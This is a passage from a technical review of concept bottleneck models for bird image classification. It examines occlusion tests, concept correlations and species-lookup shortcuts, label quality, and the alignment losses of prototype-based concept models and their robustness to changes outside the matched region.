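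Bader and colleagues then kept only 33 species that the generator drew reliably and 45 attributes that an automatic checker could recognise. They generated 500 images for each pairing and kept the 50 in which the checker was most confident of the new attribute. After four volunteers judged a sample, they removed more attributes and pairings. The final set has 32 attributes and 768 pairings, and people identified the new attribute correctly in 94.0% of the images they labelled.

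The table shows the percentage of times each model marked the new attribute as present and the percentage of times it still marked the one that was gone. The scores for new attributes cover only 17 of the 32 attributes, because the other 15 are not in the standard 112.

| Model | New attribute marked present | Removed attribute marked present | Accuracy on CUB concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent CBM | 40.8 | 48.4 | 96.7 |
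| Joint CBM | 34.3 | 46.0 | 96.9 |
| Independent CBM, instance-level labels | 32.8 | 26.4 | 85.3 |
| Joint CBM, instance-level labels | 27.1 | 32.9 | 86.0 |
| CBM with a separate network per concept | 0.4 | 0.0 | 79.4 |
| CEM | 45.7 | 12.8 | 81.3 |
| People | 94.0 | 3.2 | 82.5 |

Both standard CBMs marked the removed attribute as present more often than the new one, despite nearly 97% accuracy on real photographs. This gap between the two columns is a better guide than the result Bader and colleagues stress, that every model detected the new attribute less than half the time. A model that marks few concepts as present will fall below 50% on new attributes and do well on removed ones. Models trained on annotators' certainty instead of yes-or-no labels did this, marking 6–13% of new attributes and 6–8% of removed ones.

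The CEM has by far the largest gap in the right direction, which is better evidence in its favour than its leakage score. But its accuracy on real CUB photographs is oddly low, at 81.3%. The CBM with a separate network per concept gets 79.4% even though it appears to mark almost every concept absent, which suggests that the CEM had not learned the CUB concepts well. Its lead on the synthetic birds needs confirming with a CEM that performs normally on real photographs.

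CLIP and similar models, which label-free CBMs rely on, had the easier task of choosing one attribute from a group or "none". The best of them picked the new attribute 46.8% of the time, compared with 9.3% for random guessing and 92.4% for people. Depending on the model, they chose the removed attribute 18–27% of the time.

The use of synthetic images could explain why the CBMs failed, but the pattern of errors makes this explanation less convincing. The CBMs tended to predict the attribute typical of the species, and there is no particular reason why difficulty with generated images would produce that bias. A comparison with unedited birds from the same generator would test the explanation more directly than Bader and colleagues' comparison with real photographs.

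The edits must also often have changed more of the bird than the design implies, because volunteers recognised the intended species more than half the time for 27 of the 33 species, and more than 90% of the time for only 10. Bader and colleagues reply that the species doesn't have to be exact as long as the new attribute is visible. That is fair for testing whether a model detects a yellow crown, but less helpful for showing that the model used some other part instead of the crown, because several parts may differ from those of a real blue jay.

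### A worked occlusion test

The following test needs only part keypoints and access to the concept scores. The example uses "grey forehead".

1. Choose photographs in which the forehead is visible and grey and the model predicts the concept.
2. Record the score before the sigmoid, so that confident predictions have room to move.
3. Cover the forehead with a disc of the average training colour, large enough to hide the part's outline.
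4. Cover an unrelated part, such as the belly, with a disc of the same size.
5. Cover ten random places on the bird that don't overlap the forehead, and average the results. Do the same for the background.
6. Cover the forehead and the unrelated part together.
7. Repeat everything with a second kind of fill, such as black.

Suppose one photograph gives these invented results:

| What the mask covers | Score | Probability | Drop in score |
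|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.2 | 90% | – |
| Forehead | 1.8 | 86% | 0.4 |
| Belly | 0.6 | 65% | 1.6 |
| Random places on the bird | 1.9 | 87% | 0.3 |
| Random places in the background | 2.1 | 89% | 0.1 |
| Forehead and belly | −0.3 | 43% | 2.5 |

Hiding the forehead lowers the score by 0.4, but hiding a random patch on the bird lowers it by 0.3, so the contrast is only 0.1. Hiding the belly lowers the score by 1.6, which makes the forehead's contrast with the belly −1.2. The model therefore relies far more on the belly than on the forehead. Hiding both lowers the score by 2.5, more than the 2.0 from adding the separate drops, so each part may partly make up for the loss of the other. The forehead therefore contributes somewhat more than the 0.4 suggests. If the tester had used only the background as a control, the forehead would have looked four times as important as a random background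 patch, and the model might have passed the test.

One photograph is weak evidence, so the tester should repeat the test on a few hundred and report both contrasts for each part, along with how much they vary between photographs. The tester can also count how often the forehead mask causes a larger drop than both the belly mask and a single random patch on the bird. If the position of the mask made no difference, this would happen in about a third of photographs.

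For colour concepts, a final check is to recolour the part instead of covering it. Painting the forehead brown should lower the "grey forehead" score and raise the "brown forehead" score, while painting the belly brown should change neither. This is cruder than generating a bird, but it leaves the rest of the photograph unchanged.

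## Why concept predictors rely on other regions

An occlusion test can show that a model predicts "grey forehead" mainly from the belly, but not why it learned to, and the fix depends on the reason. If grey foreheads and grey bellies nearly always occur together in the training photographs, the training set needs photographs of birds that have only one of them. If every bird of a species has the same labels, more photographs of the same species may not help.

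### Predicting a concept from other concepts

Raman and colleagues offer a theorem about how accurately a model could predict a concept without looking at it. Suppose the model already knows some concepts perfectly and must predict another one, $c_j$. A clue is a known concept $c_i$ with a particular value $r$ that suggests the value $q$ for $c_j$. For example, a white breast suggests a white tail. Each clue has to be reliable and common:

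$$P(c_j = q \mid c_i = r) \ge 1 - \alpha, \qquad P(c_i = r) \ge \beta.$$

According to the theorem, if there are $s$ such clues, some predictor that uses only the known concepts has an error of at most

$$\epsilon \le \alpha + (1-\beta)^s.$$

If each clue is right 95% of the time ($\alpha = 0.05$) and occurs in 40% of images ($\beta = 0.4$), the limit is about 0.13 for five clues and 0.06 for ten. Such a predictor would do well on "white tail" without using any pixels from the tail.

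The predictor constructed in the proof checks the clues one by one and outputs the value indicated by the first one it finds. If it finds none, it outputs "absent". The $\alpha$ term accounts for misleading clues, and the $(1-\beta)^s$ term is meant to account for images without any clue.

The theorem is false as stated, because that second term multiplies the chances of missing each clue as if the clues occurred independently. The theorem doesn't state this assumption, and correlated concepts often violate it. Suppose the five clues are white parts that always appear together, in 40% of images. The other 60% of images then contain no clue, although the formula allows for only 8%. If half the birds in those images have white tails, the best possible predictor has an error of $0.4 \times 0.05 + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.32$, more than twice the supposed limit of 0.13.

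The proof has a smaller gap in the first term. It assumes that each clue is equally reliable whether or not the earlier clues are missing. Without that assumption, the errors of the five clues can add up to $5 \times 0.4 \times 0.05 = 0.10$ instead of 0.05.

The result would be much less interesting if we assumed the clues were independent. With five independent clues, 92% of images would contain at least one. All five would have to suggest the same value. Two clues that suggested opposite values would occur together in 16% of images, and one of them would be wrong each time, which is more error than $\alpha$ allows. The tail would then be white in at least 82% of images, so a model that always answered "white" would have an error of at most 18%.

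Raman and colleagues illustrate the idea behind the theorem with a dataset that has cherries but no strawberries, so "red fruit" and "circular fruit" are indistinguishable. A tester can measure how well other concepts predict a given one by training a small classifier to predict its label from the labels of other body parts. With class-level labels, the test images should come from species that the classifier has not seen, since the other labels would otherwise identify the species. If the classifier gets 95% on "white tail", a CBM's 95% is no evidence that it used the tail. The classifier's score shows that a shortcut exists, but the CBM may not have used it.

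### Concepts that rarely come apart

To test whether models take such shortcuts, Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023), in *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, generated images containing two to four 3D shapes from a set of six. The concepts were the shapes present. In one series, they varied the correlation between the torus (a ring) and the icosphere (a ball made of flat faces) from 0 to 1, then tested the models on images in which the shapes were uncorrelated. Accuracy for the torus stayed high at every correlation, but accuracy for the icosphere dropped once the correlation reached about 0.9, and at lower correlations when they used less training data.

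The number of images that contain only one of the two shapes helps to explain this. If each shape appears in half the images and their correlation is $\rho$, the share of images with exactly one shape is $(1-\rho)/2$. At a correlation of 0.88, that is 6%, or about 600 images in 10,000. A fifth of that data would include only about 120 such images.

At a correlation of 1, the model got 99.5% for the torus but only 43.1% for the icosphere, which is worse than guessing. It may have reported an icosphere whenever it detected a torus. If images contain two, three or four different shapes equally often, the torus and icosphere are both present or both absent in 44% of the uncorrelated images, so a model that did this would be right 44% of the time, close to the observed figure.

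When the cube and sphere always appeared together, accuracy fell for both, to 66% and 78%. Accuracy can also fall for concepts outside the correlated pair. When the cube and torus were perfectly correlated, accuracy for the cylinder fell to 77%, although the cylinder was not correlated with either. Heidemann and colleagues suspected that the model no longer learned visual features that cubes and cylinders share. Training a separate network for each concept raised the cylinder's accuracy by 21 points, which supports this explanation. A model may therefore predict one concept poorly because of a problem with a similar-looking one.

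Ordinary test images have the same correlations as the training images, so they can hide these failures. For each pair of concepts, Heidemann and colleagues propose splitting the test images into those with both concepts or neither and those with exactly one. A model that recognises each concept separately should be about equally accurate on both groups. On CUB, the accuracy gap was largest for strongly correlated pairs, such as a blue forehead and a blue crown.

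This check doesn't need heat maps or part annotations. On CUB, however, class-level labels put all images of a species in the same group, so a gap could also arise because the species with exactly one of the concepts are harder to recognise.

The check can also misidentify the feature a model relies on. In a dataset of German traffic signs, the digits 1 and 2 had a correlation of 0.64. Accuracy for "2" was lower on signs with only one of the digits, which suggested that the model used the 1 to predict the 2. Yet when Heidemann and colleagues removed the 1 from an image, neither prediction changed much, while removing the 2 changed both. They suspect that the models also used other correlated features. The accuracy gap can help choose which pairs to examine, but an occlusion test is still needed to identify what the model used.

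### Recognising the species first

Class-level labels allow another shortcut. Every photograph of a species has the same 112 labels, so a model can identify the species and then output that species' labels. Saralajew and colleagues point out that such a model could reach 100% concept accuracy without inspecting any of the parts its concepts describe. It could recognise the species from the head, the overall shape or even the background.

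The species predictions wouldn't have to be very accurate. The ordinary classifier in Koh and colleagues' comparison identified the species correctly in 82.5% of images. If it looked up the concept labels for each species it predicted, and its wrong predictions matched the true labels on only 62.5% of concepts, roughly chance level for CUB, its concept accuracy would be $0.825 + 0.175 \times 0.625 = 93.4\%$. Most mistakes are probably between similar species, which would raise the figure. Standard CBMs reach about 95%, so we can't tell them apart from a species classifier with a table of labels by concept accuracy alone.

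Saralajew and colleagues provide direct evidence that the labels influence which image regions a model uses. They trained the same patch-based model with each kind of label. With class-level labels, the peaks of its concept maps landed on the right part at a rate of 0.80 for head concepts and 0.18 for body concepts, a ratio of 4.4. With instance-level labels, the rates were 0.59 and 0.46, a ratio of 1.3. This fits the lookup explanation, because the head is especially useful for telling species apart. The instance-level version also gave uncertain labels less weight, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large shift.

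A tester can distinguish a species lookup from a shortcut between concepts by keeping the species fixed. If the males of a species have red breasts and the females brown ones, a model that uses the breast should give them different "red breast" scores, while a model that looks up the species will give them nearly the same score. If the score changes when only the belly differs, the model is probably using a correlation between parts. The tester can also leave some species out of training. A model that looks up species has no stored labels for these, so its concept predictions should resemble those for the most similar species in the training data.

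### Accurate labels are not enough

Labels that don't match the image may confuse a model, but removing those errors doesn't guarantee that the model will use the right region. In *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024) tested this with pictures of three playing cards. Each concept was a particular card, such as the four of clubs, and the class was the poker hand. Every card labelled as present was visible.

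The dataset had three versions, each with 10,000 images. The first used cards drawn at random from a full deck. The second balanced the types of hand, which made some cards appear together more often than others. The third used only 11 cards and gave each of six hands one fixed set of three, so its labels worked like CUB's class-level labels. The CBMs got more than 99.9% of concepts right on all three versions.

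Furby and colleagues then used LRP to measure how much of the positive evidence for a card came from that card. If a model used all three cards equally, the share would be about a third. In the first two versions, the share was 70–80% for most cards. A network trained without concept labels reached only 30–40%. In the third version, the shares varied widely and most were low, despite near-perfect accuracy.

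In the third version, the model located the four of clubs and four of spades well, and both cards appear in two different hands. The two and four of hearts appear only in the straight flush, always together, so the model could not learn from the training data which card was which. Furby and colleagues also apply this explanation to the three of hearts, but their own list shows it in another hand too.

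A high share can also be misleading. It was high for the five of clubs, but the maps for the five of diamonds and ten of hearts highlighted the five of clubs too. The model had apparently used one card to recognise the whole hand. This was visible from comparing maps across concepts but not from the score for a single concept.

The results on chest X-rays are less convincing. Furby and colleagues used 13 findings from the CheXpert dataset as concepts and compared models trained on the original labels for each image with models trained on class-level labels. With the original labels, the maps differed between findings, while the class-level models highlighted nearly the same places for every finding in an image. But even with the original labels, the average share of positive evidence inside the regions radiologists outlined stayed below 40%, and the class-level models did better for some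 findings, including lung opacity. The class-level models also predicted only 58–64% of concepts correctly, so their similar maps may partly reflect poor training. The maps came from guided Grad-CAM, which failed the random-weights test on single-object images.

The card experiments show that a standard CBM can learn to use the right regions without location labels. Cards are a favourable case, though, because each has its own printed symbols and a clear border. A bird's crown and forehead are much harder to separate, even with perfect labels.

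### Depth, training and concept combinations

Raman and colleagues looked for causes in the model itself, using synthetic images whose shapes were independent and correctly labelled. They trained convolutional networks with three to seven layers, and every network reached perfect concept accuracy. They then measured locality leakage, the largest change in a concept's prediction that an adversary could cause by altering the image outside that concept's region. It was at least 0.4 for every model, and above 0.9 on every dataset for seven-layer models.

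Deeper networks usually have more parameters and larger receptive fields, either of which could be the real cause. Raman and colleagues therefore ran one series that held the number of parameters constant and another that held the receptive field constant. In both, leakage never fell as depth increased from four to seven layers, and it reached 1.0 at seven. Adding noise to the images didn't change the trend. They conclude that depth is mainly responsible, although neither series controlled both factors at once.

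Multilayer perceptrons, which connect every unit in one layer to every unit in the next, didn't follow this pattern. The table gives their average leakage.

| Layers | 5 units wide | 10 units wide | 15 units wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

Raman and colleagues say that greater depth generally lowers leakage here, perhaps because narrow layers restrict the information that gets through. The evidence is weak, because leakage rose again between two and three layers for the two wider networks, and several averages varied by about 0.3 between runs. The table does show that the effect of depth in convolutional networks doesn't hold for all networks.

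Changing the training procedure didn't solve the problem either:

- Early stopping reduced leakage only at the cost of accuracy. Models trained for 30 or more epochs (passes through the training data) had perfect accuracy and leakage of at least 0.9.
- Strong weight decay, which penalises large weights, lowered leakage to about 0.5 but also reduced accuracy.
- Adversarial training, which adds deliberately altered images, left leakage between 0.6 and 0.9. In shallow networks it made leakage worse.

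These experiments explain vulnerability to tampering better than a failed occlusion test. The seven-layer CBM had the worst possible leakage but still responded mainly to the relevant shape under masking. Raman and colleagues recommend smaller models, but their depth results give little reason to expect that a shallower network would stop predicting tail colour from the chest. On CUB, Saralajew and colleagues found that the receptive field was the main influence on how much species information the concept scores carried. These results don't establish whether average pooling is also a cause.

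The variety of the training data had a clearer effect on ordinary images. Raman and colleagues kept between 25% and 100% of the concept combinations in the training set and discarded images with the others. Keeping more combinations lowered the locality intervention metric. With half of them, it fell to 0.06 on the synthetic images and 0.14 on CUB and COCO, and adding more brought smaller reductions.

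Discarding combinations also discards images, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of variety from that of the amount of data. On CUB with class-level labels, each species has one combination, so keeping half the combinations also means keeping about half the species. A fairer test would compare training sets of the same size, one with many combinations and one with few.

### Causes specific to post-hoc models

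Post-hoc concept bottleneck models (CBMs) learn concepts on top of a frozen network, often using images or labels from elsewhere. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) identifies two ways this goes wrong. The paper tests whether a concept score matches the concept, not which image region the score comes from, but both problems can lead a model to use the wrong evidence.

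The first reason is that the images used to learn a concept can differ from the images the model will classify. Schmalwasser and colleagues tested this on synthetic pictures of coloured, textured shapes. When they learned concepts from abstract patterns, the model recognised them in 98% of similar patterns but was right about them only 77% of the time on the shapes. The trained class predictor still classified every shape correctly because it compensated for the bad concept scores, which hid the problem. When the researchers replaced it with the correct rule for turning concepts into classes, classification accuracy fell to 21%.

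The second cause is labels from a vision-language model that are wrong in a consistent way. Let $\tilde c(x)$ be the label used in training, $c^*(x)$ the true label and $f(x)$ the frozen network's features. Label errors do no harm, on average, if

$$\mathbb E\big[(\tilde c(x) - c^*(x))\, f(x)\big] = 0,$$

that is, if they are unrelated to anything the network detects in the image. If a labeller marks "boat" whenever it detects water, the errors are strongly related to the water, and the model learns to predict boats from it. Schmalwasser and colleagues randomly flipped 25% of the correct labels, and the model still got 98% of concepts right. With labels from CLIP, it got 56%.

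The condition applies to concept predictors that are linear or close to it, but it also helps explain why class-level labels can do more harm than other labels with the same error rate. If a species is labelled "black tail" and the tail is often hidden, the errors all occur in photographs of that species, and the network can learn to predict "black tail" by recognising the species. A crowdworker's careless mistakes are more likely to cancel out.

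Correlation between concepts affects post-hoc models too. Concepts that often occur together can end up with similar directions in the network's feature space. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) adds a loss that pushes these directions towards right angles while keeping each one aligned with its concept. In tests on photographs of celebrities and on synthetic birds, this made it possible to insert or remove one of two correlated concepts with less effect on the other. But perpendicular directions don't guarantee that the concepts come from different image regions. Checking that would need a separate location or occlusion test.

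### What better data can repair

The most useful images to add contain one of two correlated concepts without the other. If a few already exist, giving them more weight in training can help. Heidemann and colleagues trained a separate model for each concept and increased the loss on these images. For the icosphere, a weight of 12 raised accuracy from 93.4% to 97.0% at a correlation of 0.88, and a weight of 14 raised it from 71.9% to 80.6% at a correlation of 0.94. They seem to have chosen the best weights using the same uncorrelated images they tested on, so the gains may be somewhat overstated. They also corrected only one pair at a time, while CUB has more than a hundred pairs with correlations above 0.6. An image that separates one pair may strengthen the correlation in another.

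Weighting can't help if two concepts always occur together. The options are then to find or create images that show one without the other, or to merge the two into one concept. A merged concept such as "blue forehead and crown" is less detailed, but it doesn't require the model to make a distinction it had no way to learn.

Where labels describe the species, relabelling individual photographs stops rewarding the model for inferring concepts from the species. If only some photographs can be relabelled, it makes sense to start with parts that are often hidden and with species whose males and females differ, since those label errors follow a pattern. For a post-hoc model, the best concept examples come from the images it will classify. When that isn't possible, Schmalwasser and colleagues suggest training a simple classifier on the frozen network's features to tell the borrowed images from the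 target images. In their tests, the more easily the classifier separated the two sets, the worse the concepts transferred, with a correlation above 0.9. This check needs no concept labels for the target images.

Better labels didn't fix localization for every part of the bird. With instance-level labels, the concept maps in Saralajew and colleagues' test peaked on the right part in only 8% of cases for tail concepts and 4% for leg concepts, far below the rates for the head and body.

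## Predicting concepts from part-prototypes

More varied training images and better labels remove some of the causes of errors such as predicting "grey forehead" from the belly. Changing the architecture is another option. Huang and colleagues suspect that average pooling causes misplaced concepts, so they built a model without it. It compares each position of the feature map with learned part-prototypes and predicts concepts from the best matches. It scores far higher on concept trustworthiness than a standard CBM, but it is less clear how much of the increase comes from using the right image regions.

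### ProtoPNet, the source of the design

The idea comes from ProtoPNet, a species classifier that Chen, Li and colleagues introduced in *This Looks Like That* (2018). A prototype $p$ in this network is a vector of the same length as the feature vector $z(u,v)$ at one position of the feature map. For a bird photograph 224 pixels wide, the map has 7×7 positions, so ProtoPNet computes 49 distances per prototype. It converts them into similarities:

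$$\text{Sim}(z(u,v), p) = \log \frac{\lVert z(u,v) - p \rVert^2 + 1}{\lVert z(u,v) - p \rVert^2 + \epsilon}.$$

The tiny constant $\epsilon$ keeps the similarity finite when the two vectors are identical. ProtoPNet then keeps only the highest of the 49 similarities, so one closely matching position is enough for a prototype to count as present.

In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow had a similarity of 3.95 to a prototype of that species' head and 1.45 to a prototype of a Brewer's sparrow head. Ignoring $\epsilon$, these correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31.

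Each of the 200 species in CUB has ten prototypes. During training, one loss term pulls each photograph's closest feature vector towards a prototype of its own species, and another pushes its feature vectors away from the prototypes of other species. Chen and colleagues then replace each prototype with the nearest feature vector from a training photograph of the same species. The training patch that the user sees comes from that photograph.

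These prototypes have no names, so if the training patch shows a grey forehead, the user still has to guess whether the network matched its colour, its shape or, as in Hoffmann and colleagues' experiment, its compression artefacts.

### From prototypes to named concepts

Huang and colleagues add names by placing a concept predictor on top of the prototypes. Their model works as follows:

1. The backbone turns the photograph into a feature map with 64 numbers at each position.
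2. The model compares each of 2,000 prototypes $p_j$ with every position, which gives a similarity map $l_j(u,v) = \text{Sim}(z(u,v), p_j)$.
3. It keeps the maximum of each map, $a_j = \max_{u,v} l_j(u,v)$.
4. A linear layer computes a score for each concept $c$ from the 2,000 maxima, $s_c = \sum_j \omega_{c,j}\, a_j$ plus a constant.
5. The class predictor takes the concept probabilities and outputs the species.

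The concept map is the average of the similarity maps of the ten prototypes with the largest weights for that concept:

$$l_c(u,v) = \frac{1}{10} \sum_{j \in \text{Top}_{10}(\omega_c)} l_j(u,v).$$

A small invented example shows how the score and the map can differ. Suppose a model has three prototypes and four positions, and its maps average only the two prototypes with the largest weights. For "grey forehead", it computes these values:

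| Prototype | Forehead | Wing | Belly | Background | Maximum | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 3.0 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| B | 2.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| C | 0.4 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 0.1 | 4.0 | 0.4 | 1.6 |

The contributions add up to 4.4. Adding the constant of −2.4 gives a score of 2.0, which is a probability of 88%. The map averages prototypes A and B, which gives 2.5 at the forehead, 0.3 at the wing, 0.8 at the belly and 0.15 in the background. Its peak is on the forehead, so it would count as a hit. But prototype C matched the belly, and without its contribution the probability would be 60%.

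A tester could draw a more accurate map from the same numbers. Each maximum comes from a single position, so the tester can assign the whole contribution to that position. The forehead then gets 2.8, the belly 1.6 and the other positions nothing. These values plus the constant equal the score. This map would cover all 2,000 prototypes, including those with negative weights, and the tester could use it to rescore the model without retraining.

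Taking a maximum stops weak responses at many positions from adding up to a strong one, but it doesn't tie a prototype to any part of the bird. Shuffling the positions of the feature map changes neither the average nor the maximum. If a grey belly has a feature vector close to a grey-forehead prototype, the model will match the prototype to the belly.

Huang and colleagues therefore identify two conditions for reliable concept maps. The features at each position must describe the image at that position, and each concept must rely mainly on prototypes of the right part. They add two losses for the first condition and one for the second.

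### Cross-layer alignment

The early layers of a convolutional network have small receptive fields, so their features still correspond closely to places in the image. Cross-layer alignment therefore trains the similarity between each pair of positions in the last feature map to match their similarity in a shallow map. If the forehead and belly have very different shallow features, their deep features should differ too.

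The shallow map has more positions than the deep one, so several shallow positions have to be combined for each deep position. If the shallow map is 56×56 and the deep map 7×7, each deep position corresponds to an 8×8 block, whose features the method joins into one long vector. With $\phi$ for the table of pairwise similarities, $z_d$ for the deep map and $z_s$ for the resized shallow map, the loss is

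$$\mathcal L_{\text{CLA}} = \frac{1}{E} \sum_{e=1}^{E} \left\lVert \phi(z_d^{(e)}) - \phi(z_s^{(e)}) \right\rVert_2^2.$$

The index $e$ is the width of the window being compared. Huang and colleagues set $E = 2$, so the loss compares single positions and 2×2 windows. The larger windows are meant to capture coarser differences, such as between the head and a wing. Training treats the shallow similarities as fixed targets, so the network cannot lower the loss by changing the shallow layers to match the deep ones.

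In 2022, Huang and colleagues used a simpler version to improve ordinary part-prototype networks. That version compared only single positions and ignored differences below a threshold.

Shallow features are an imperfect guide because they mostly describe colours and textures. A grey forehead and a grey belly may have similar shallow features, in which case the loss would push their deep features together and make it harder for a prototype to match only one of them.

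### Cross-image alignment

If someone flips a photograph so that the bird's head moves from left to right, the features of the head should move with it. Cross-image alignment penalises the network when they don't:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{CIA}} = \left\lVert f(T(x)) - T(f(x)) \right\rVert_2^2.$$

Here $f$ is the backbone and $T$ is a flip, rotation or similar change. The first term is the feature map of the changed photograph, and the second is the original photograph's feature map after the same change. Huang and colleagues hold the second term fixed during training. Otherwise, the network could reduce the loss to zero by outputting zeros everywhere.

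But features can move correctly without being local. Suppose the vector at each position is the local features plus their average over the whole image. A flip leaves that average unchanged, so the loss can be zero even though every position carries information about the whole bird. Cross-layer alignment partly protects against this, because a large shared component would make the deep features at different positions too similar.

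### Prediction alignment

The third loss concerns which prototypes each concept uses. Huang and colleagues sort the concepts into $T$ groups, with all the concepts in a group referring to the same part. They then calculate the centre of each concept map as an average of the positions, weighted by the map's values:

$$k_c(x) = \frac{\sum_{u,v} l_c(u,v)\,(u,v)}{\sum_{u,v} l_c(u,v)}.$$

The loss adds a grouping term and a division term, $\mathcal L_{\text{PA}} = \mathcal L_{\text{grp}} + \mathcal L_{\text{div}}$. With $\mathcal C_i$ for the concepts in group $i$, they are

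$$\mathcal L_{\text{grp}} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{i} \sum_{\substack{c, c' \in \mathcal C_i \\ c \neq c'}} \lVert k_c(x) - k_{c'}(x) \rVert_2^2,$$

$$\mathcal L_{\text{div}} = -\frac{1}{T^2} \sum_{i \neq j} \sum_{c \in \mathcal C_i} \sum_{c' \in \mathcal C_j} \lVert k_c(x) - k_{c'}(x) \rVert_2^2.$$

The first term pulls "grey forehead" and "black forehead" towards the same place, and the second pushes both away from "white belly".

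Neither term uses the true location of any part. If all the forehead maps were centred on the belly and all the belly maps on the forehead, these terms would give the same loss as if both were in the right place. Only the concept loss can favour the correct arrangement, and on CUB it may do so weakly, since a model can also predict the labels by recognising the species.

The division term also rewards placing the maps of different groups further apart than the parts really are. Suppose the breast and belly belong to different groups and lie one cell apart in a photograph, so their squared distance is 1. Moving their maps to opposite corners of a 7×7 grid would increase the squared distance to 72 and lower the loss, although both maps would then be wrong. The concept loss has to counteract this as well.

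The loss also acts only on the ten prototypes in each map. In the invented example, it would not discourage "grey forehead" from using prototype C, because C is not in the map. In the full model, 1,990 of the 2,000 prototypes lie outside any one concept's map, so training could correct the map while much of the score still came from other regions.

Huang and colleagues correctly say that their training uses no location annotations, but the groups supply information about parts that a standard CBM doesn't get. The groups are easy to make, since the part is usually in the concept's name. A fairer comparison would train a standard CBM with the same loss, which is feasible because a linear predictor on pooled features already has an exact map for each concept.

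### What each loss added

Huang and colleagues trained the complete model for 18 epochs to minimise the plain sum of the concept loss, the task loss and the three alignment losses, and averaged the results over four runs. They also added the losses one at a time on the same eight backbones they had used to test the older CBMs. The table gives the trustworthiness scores for ResNet34 and averages calculated from the published results, all in percent.

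| Model | ResNet34 | Five convolutional backbones | Three transformers | All eight | Class accuracy, all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CBM | 21.1 | 22.7 | 12.6 | 18.9 | 79.3 |
| Prototypes only | 43.2 | 45.2 | 33.1 | 40.7 | 81.2 |
| + cross-layer alignment | 52.4 | 50.4 | 36.4 | 45.2 | 81.0 |
| + prediction alignment | 64.1 | 63.0 | 42.2 | 55.2 | 81.1 |
| + cross-image alignment | 70.5 | 67.3 | 45.3 | 59.1 | 81.5 |

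The full model scores 40.2 points higher than the standard CBM on average, and its class accuracy matches that of a classifier without concepts. Predicting concepts through prototypes therefore did not visibly reduce accuracy on these cropped photographs.

About 22 of the 40 points came from the first step, which replaced pooling with prototypes. That step also replaced the Grad-CAM++ maps with the model's own, so we can't credit the whole gain to the architecture. The later steps are easier to compare because they kept the same kind of map. They added about 18 points, 10 of them from prediction alignment. The prediction alignment loss trains the maps directly, so its gain is weaker evidence that the model changed which regions it used.

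The other two losses together added about 8 points. Neither uses information about concepts or parts, so this gain is harder to attribute to training directly on what the test measures. But Huang and colleagues didn't report a version with these two losses and no prediction alignment, and the gain from each loss may depend on which others were already in use.

Pooling can't be the only reason for the standard CBM's low scores, because the post-hoc CBM also works with pooled features, yet on the convolutional backbones it scored much closer to the prototype model without the added losses than to the standard CBM. On DenseNet-121, this prototype model scored 45.9%, slightly less than the post-hoc CBM's 46.4%. On the other four convolutional backbones, the prototype model scored 5 to 11 points higher than the post-hoc CBM.

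The results for transformers are also less impressive. The full model scored lowest on Swin-S, at 42.4%. If a random peak would score 16%, that is about 31% of the way from chance to a perfect score, compared with 65% for ResNet34. One possible reason is that transformers exchange information between patches from the early layers on, which would make their shallow features less reliable for locating concepts.

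All these scores come from CUB. Huang and colleagues also compared their model's class accuracy with the post-hoc CBM's on skin lesions and on two datasets of small everyday images. Their model was more accurate on all three, with 96.6% against 94.7% on the skin lesions. Class accuracy doesn't measure whether the model predicted its concepts from the right regions.

### The patch-drop test

A model could produce a better concept map and still compute the concept score from the wrong region, so Huang and colleagues ran a test that doesn't use maps. For each of ten groups of concepts, they used CUB's part annotations and bird outlines to find the relevant part and set its pixels to zero. They measured how accurately the model predicted the group's concepts before and after this change.

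Huang and colleagues compared the prototype model with and without the three alignment losses. The two versions had similar concept accuracy on intact photographs. When the relevant part was removed, the accuracy of the model with the losses fell considerably, which they take as evidence that it predicts more concepts from the right regions. This is the best evidence that the alignment losses changed how the model predicts concepts, and not only its maps.

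However, like Jeon and colleagues' deletion test, the experiment has no control mask, so the full model might simply be more sensitive to black patches anywhere on the bird. It also omits the standard CBM, so it does not show whether prototypes respond better than pooled features when a part is masked.

The similar accuracy on intact photographs is also partly a concern, because with class-level labels it may mean that the full model still infers some hidden parts from the rest of the bird.

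### Influence from outside the matched region

The maximum selects one position, but the feature vector there can still have a wide receptive field. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* makes the same point about ProtoPNet and its successors, in which the backbone's receptive field limits how small a region a prototype can represent.

In *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) measured how much this matters. For each CUB test photograph, they took the prototype with the strongest match and drew a box around the top 10% of its similarity map. They then changed only the pixels outside the box to weaken the match as much as possible.

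In a ProtoPNet with a ResNet34 backbone, adversarial changes outside the box reduced the strength of the match by 23.7% on average and lowered species accuracy from 76.4% to 68.2%. Ordinary differences in background would probably have less effect, but these results show that the match depends on more than the box a user sees.

Sacha and colleagues tried two remedies. The first covers random rectangles with grey or noise in half of the training images. The second runs each training image through the network again with everything outside the matched region masked, and penalises differences between the two similarity maps.

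| Training of ProtoPNet (ResNet34) | Fall in match strength | Species accuracy before changes | Species accuracy after changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.7% | 76.4% | 68.2% |
| Random rectangles | 5.0% | 78.6% | 77.0% |
| Random rectangles and second pass | 1.7% | 76.5% | 74.0% |

The random rectangles removed most of the problem and slightly improved accuracy on unchanged photographs. They add little to the training time, while the second pass makes training about 40% longer. One could train a concept model the same way, but Sacha and colleagues tested only species classifiers.

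The similarity function seems to matter too. In TesNet, a related network that projects feature vectors onto prototypes instead of measuring distances, the match weakened by only 3.4% without either remedy. Removing TesNet's special training losses made little difference, so Sacha and colleagues suspect that the projection explains the smaller drop.

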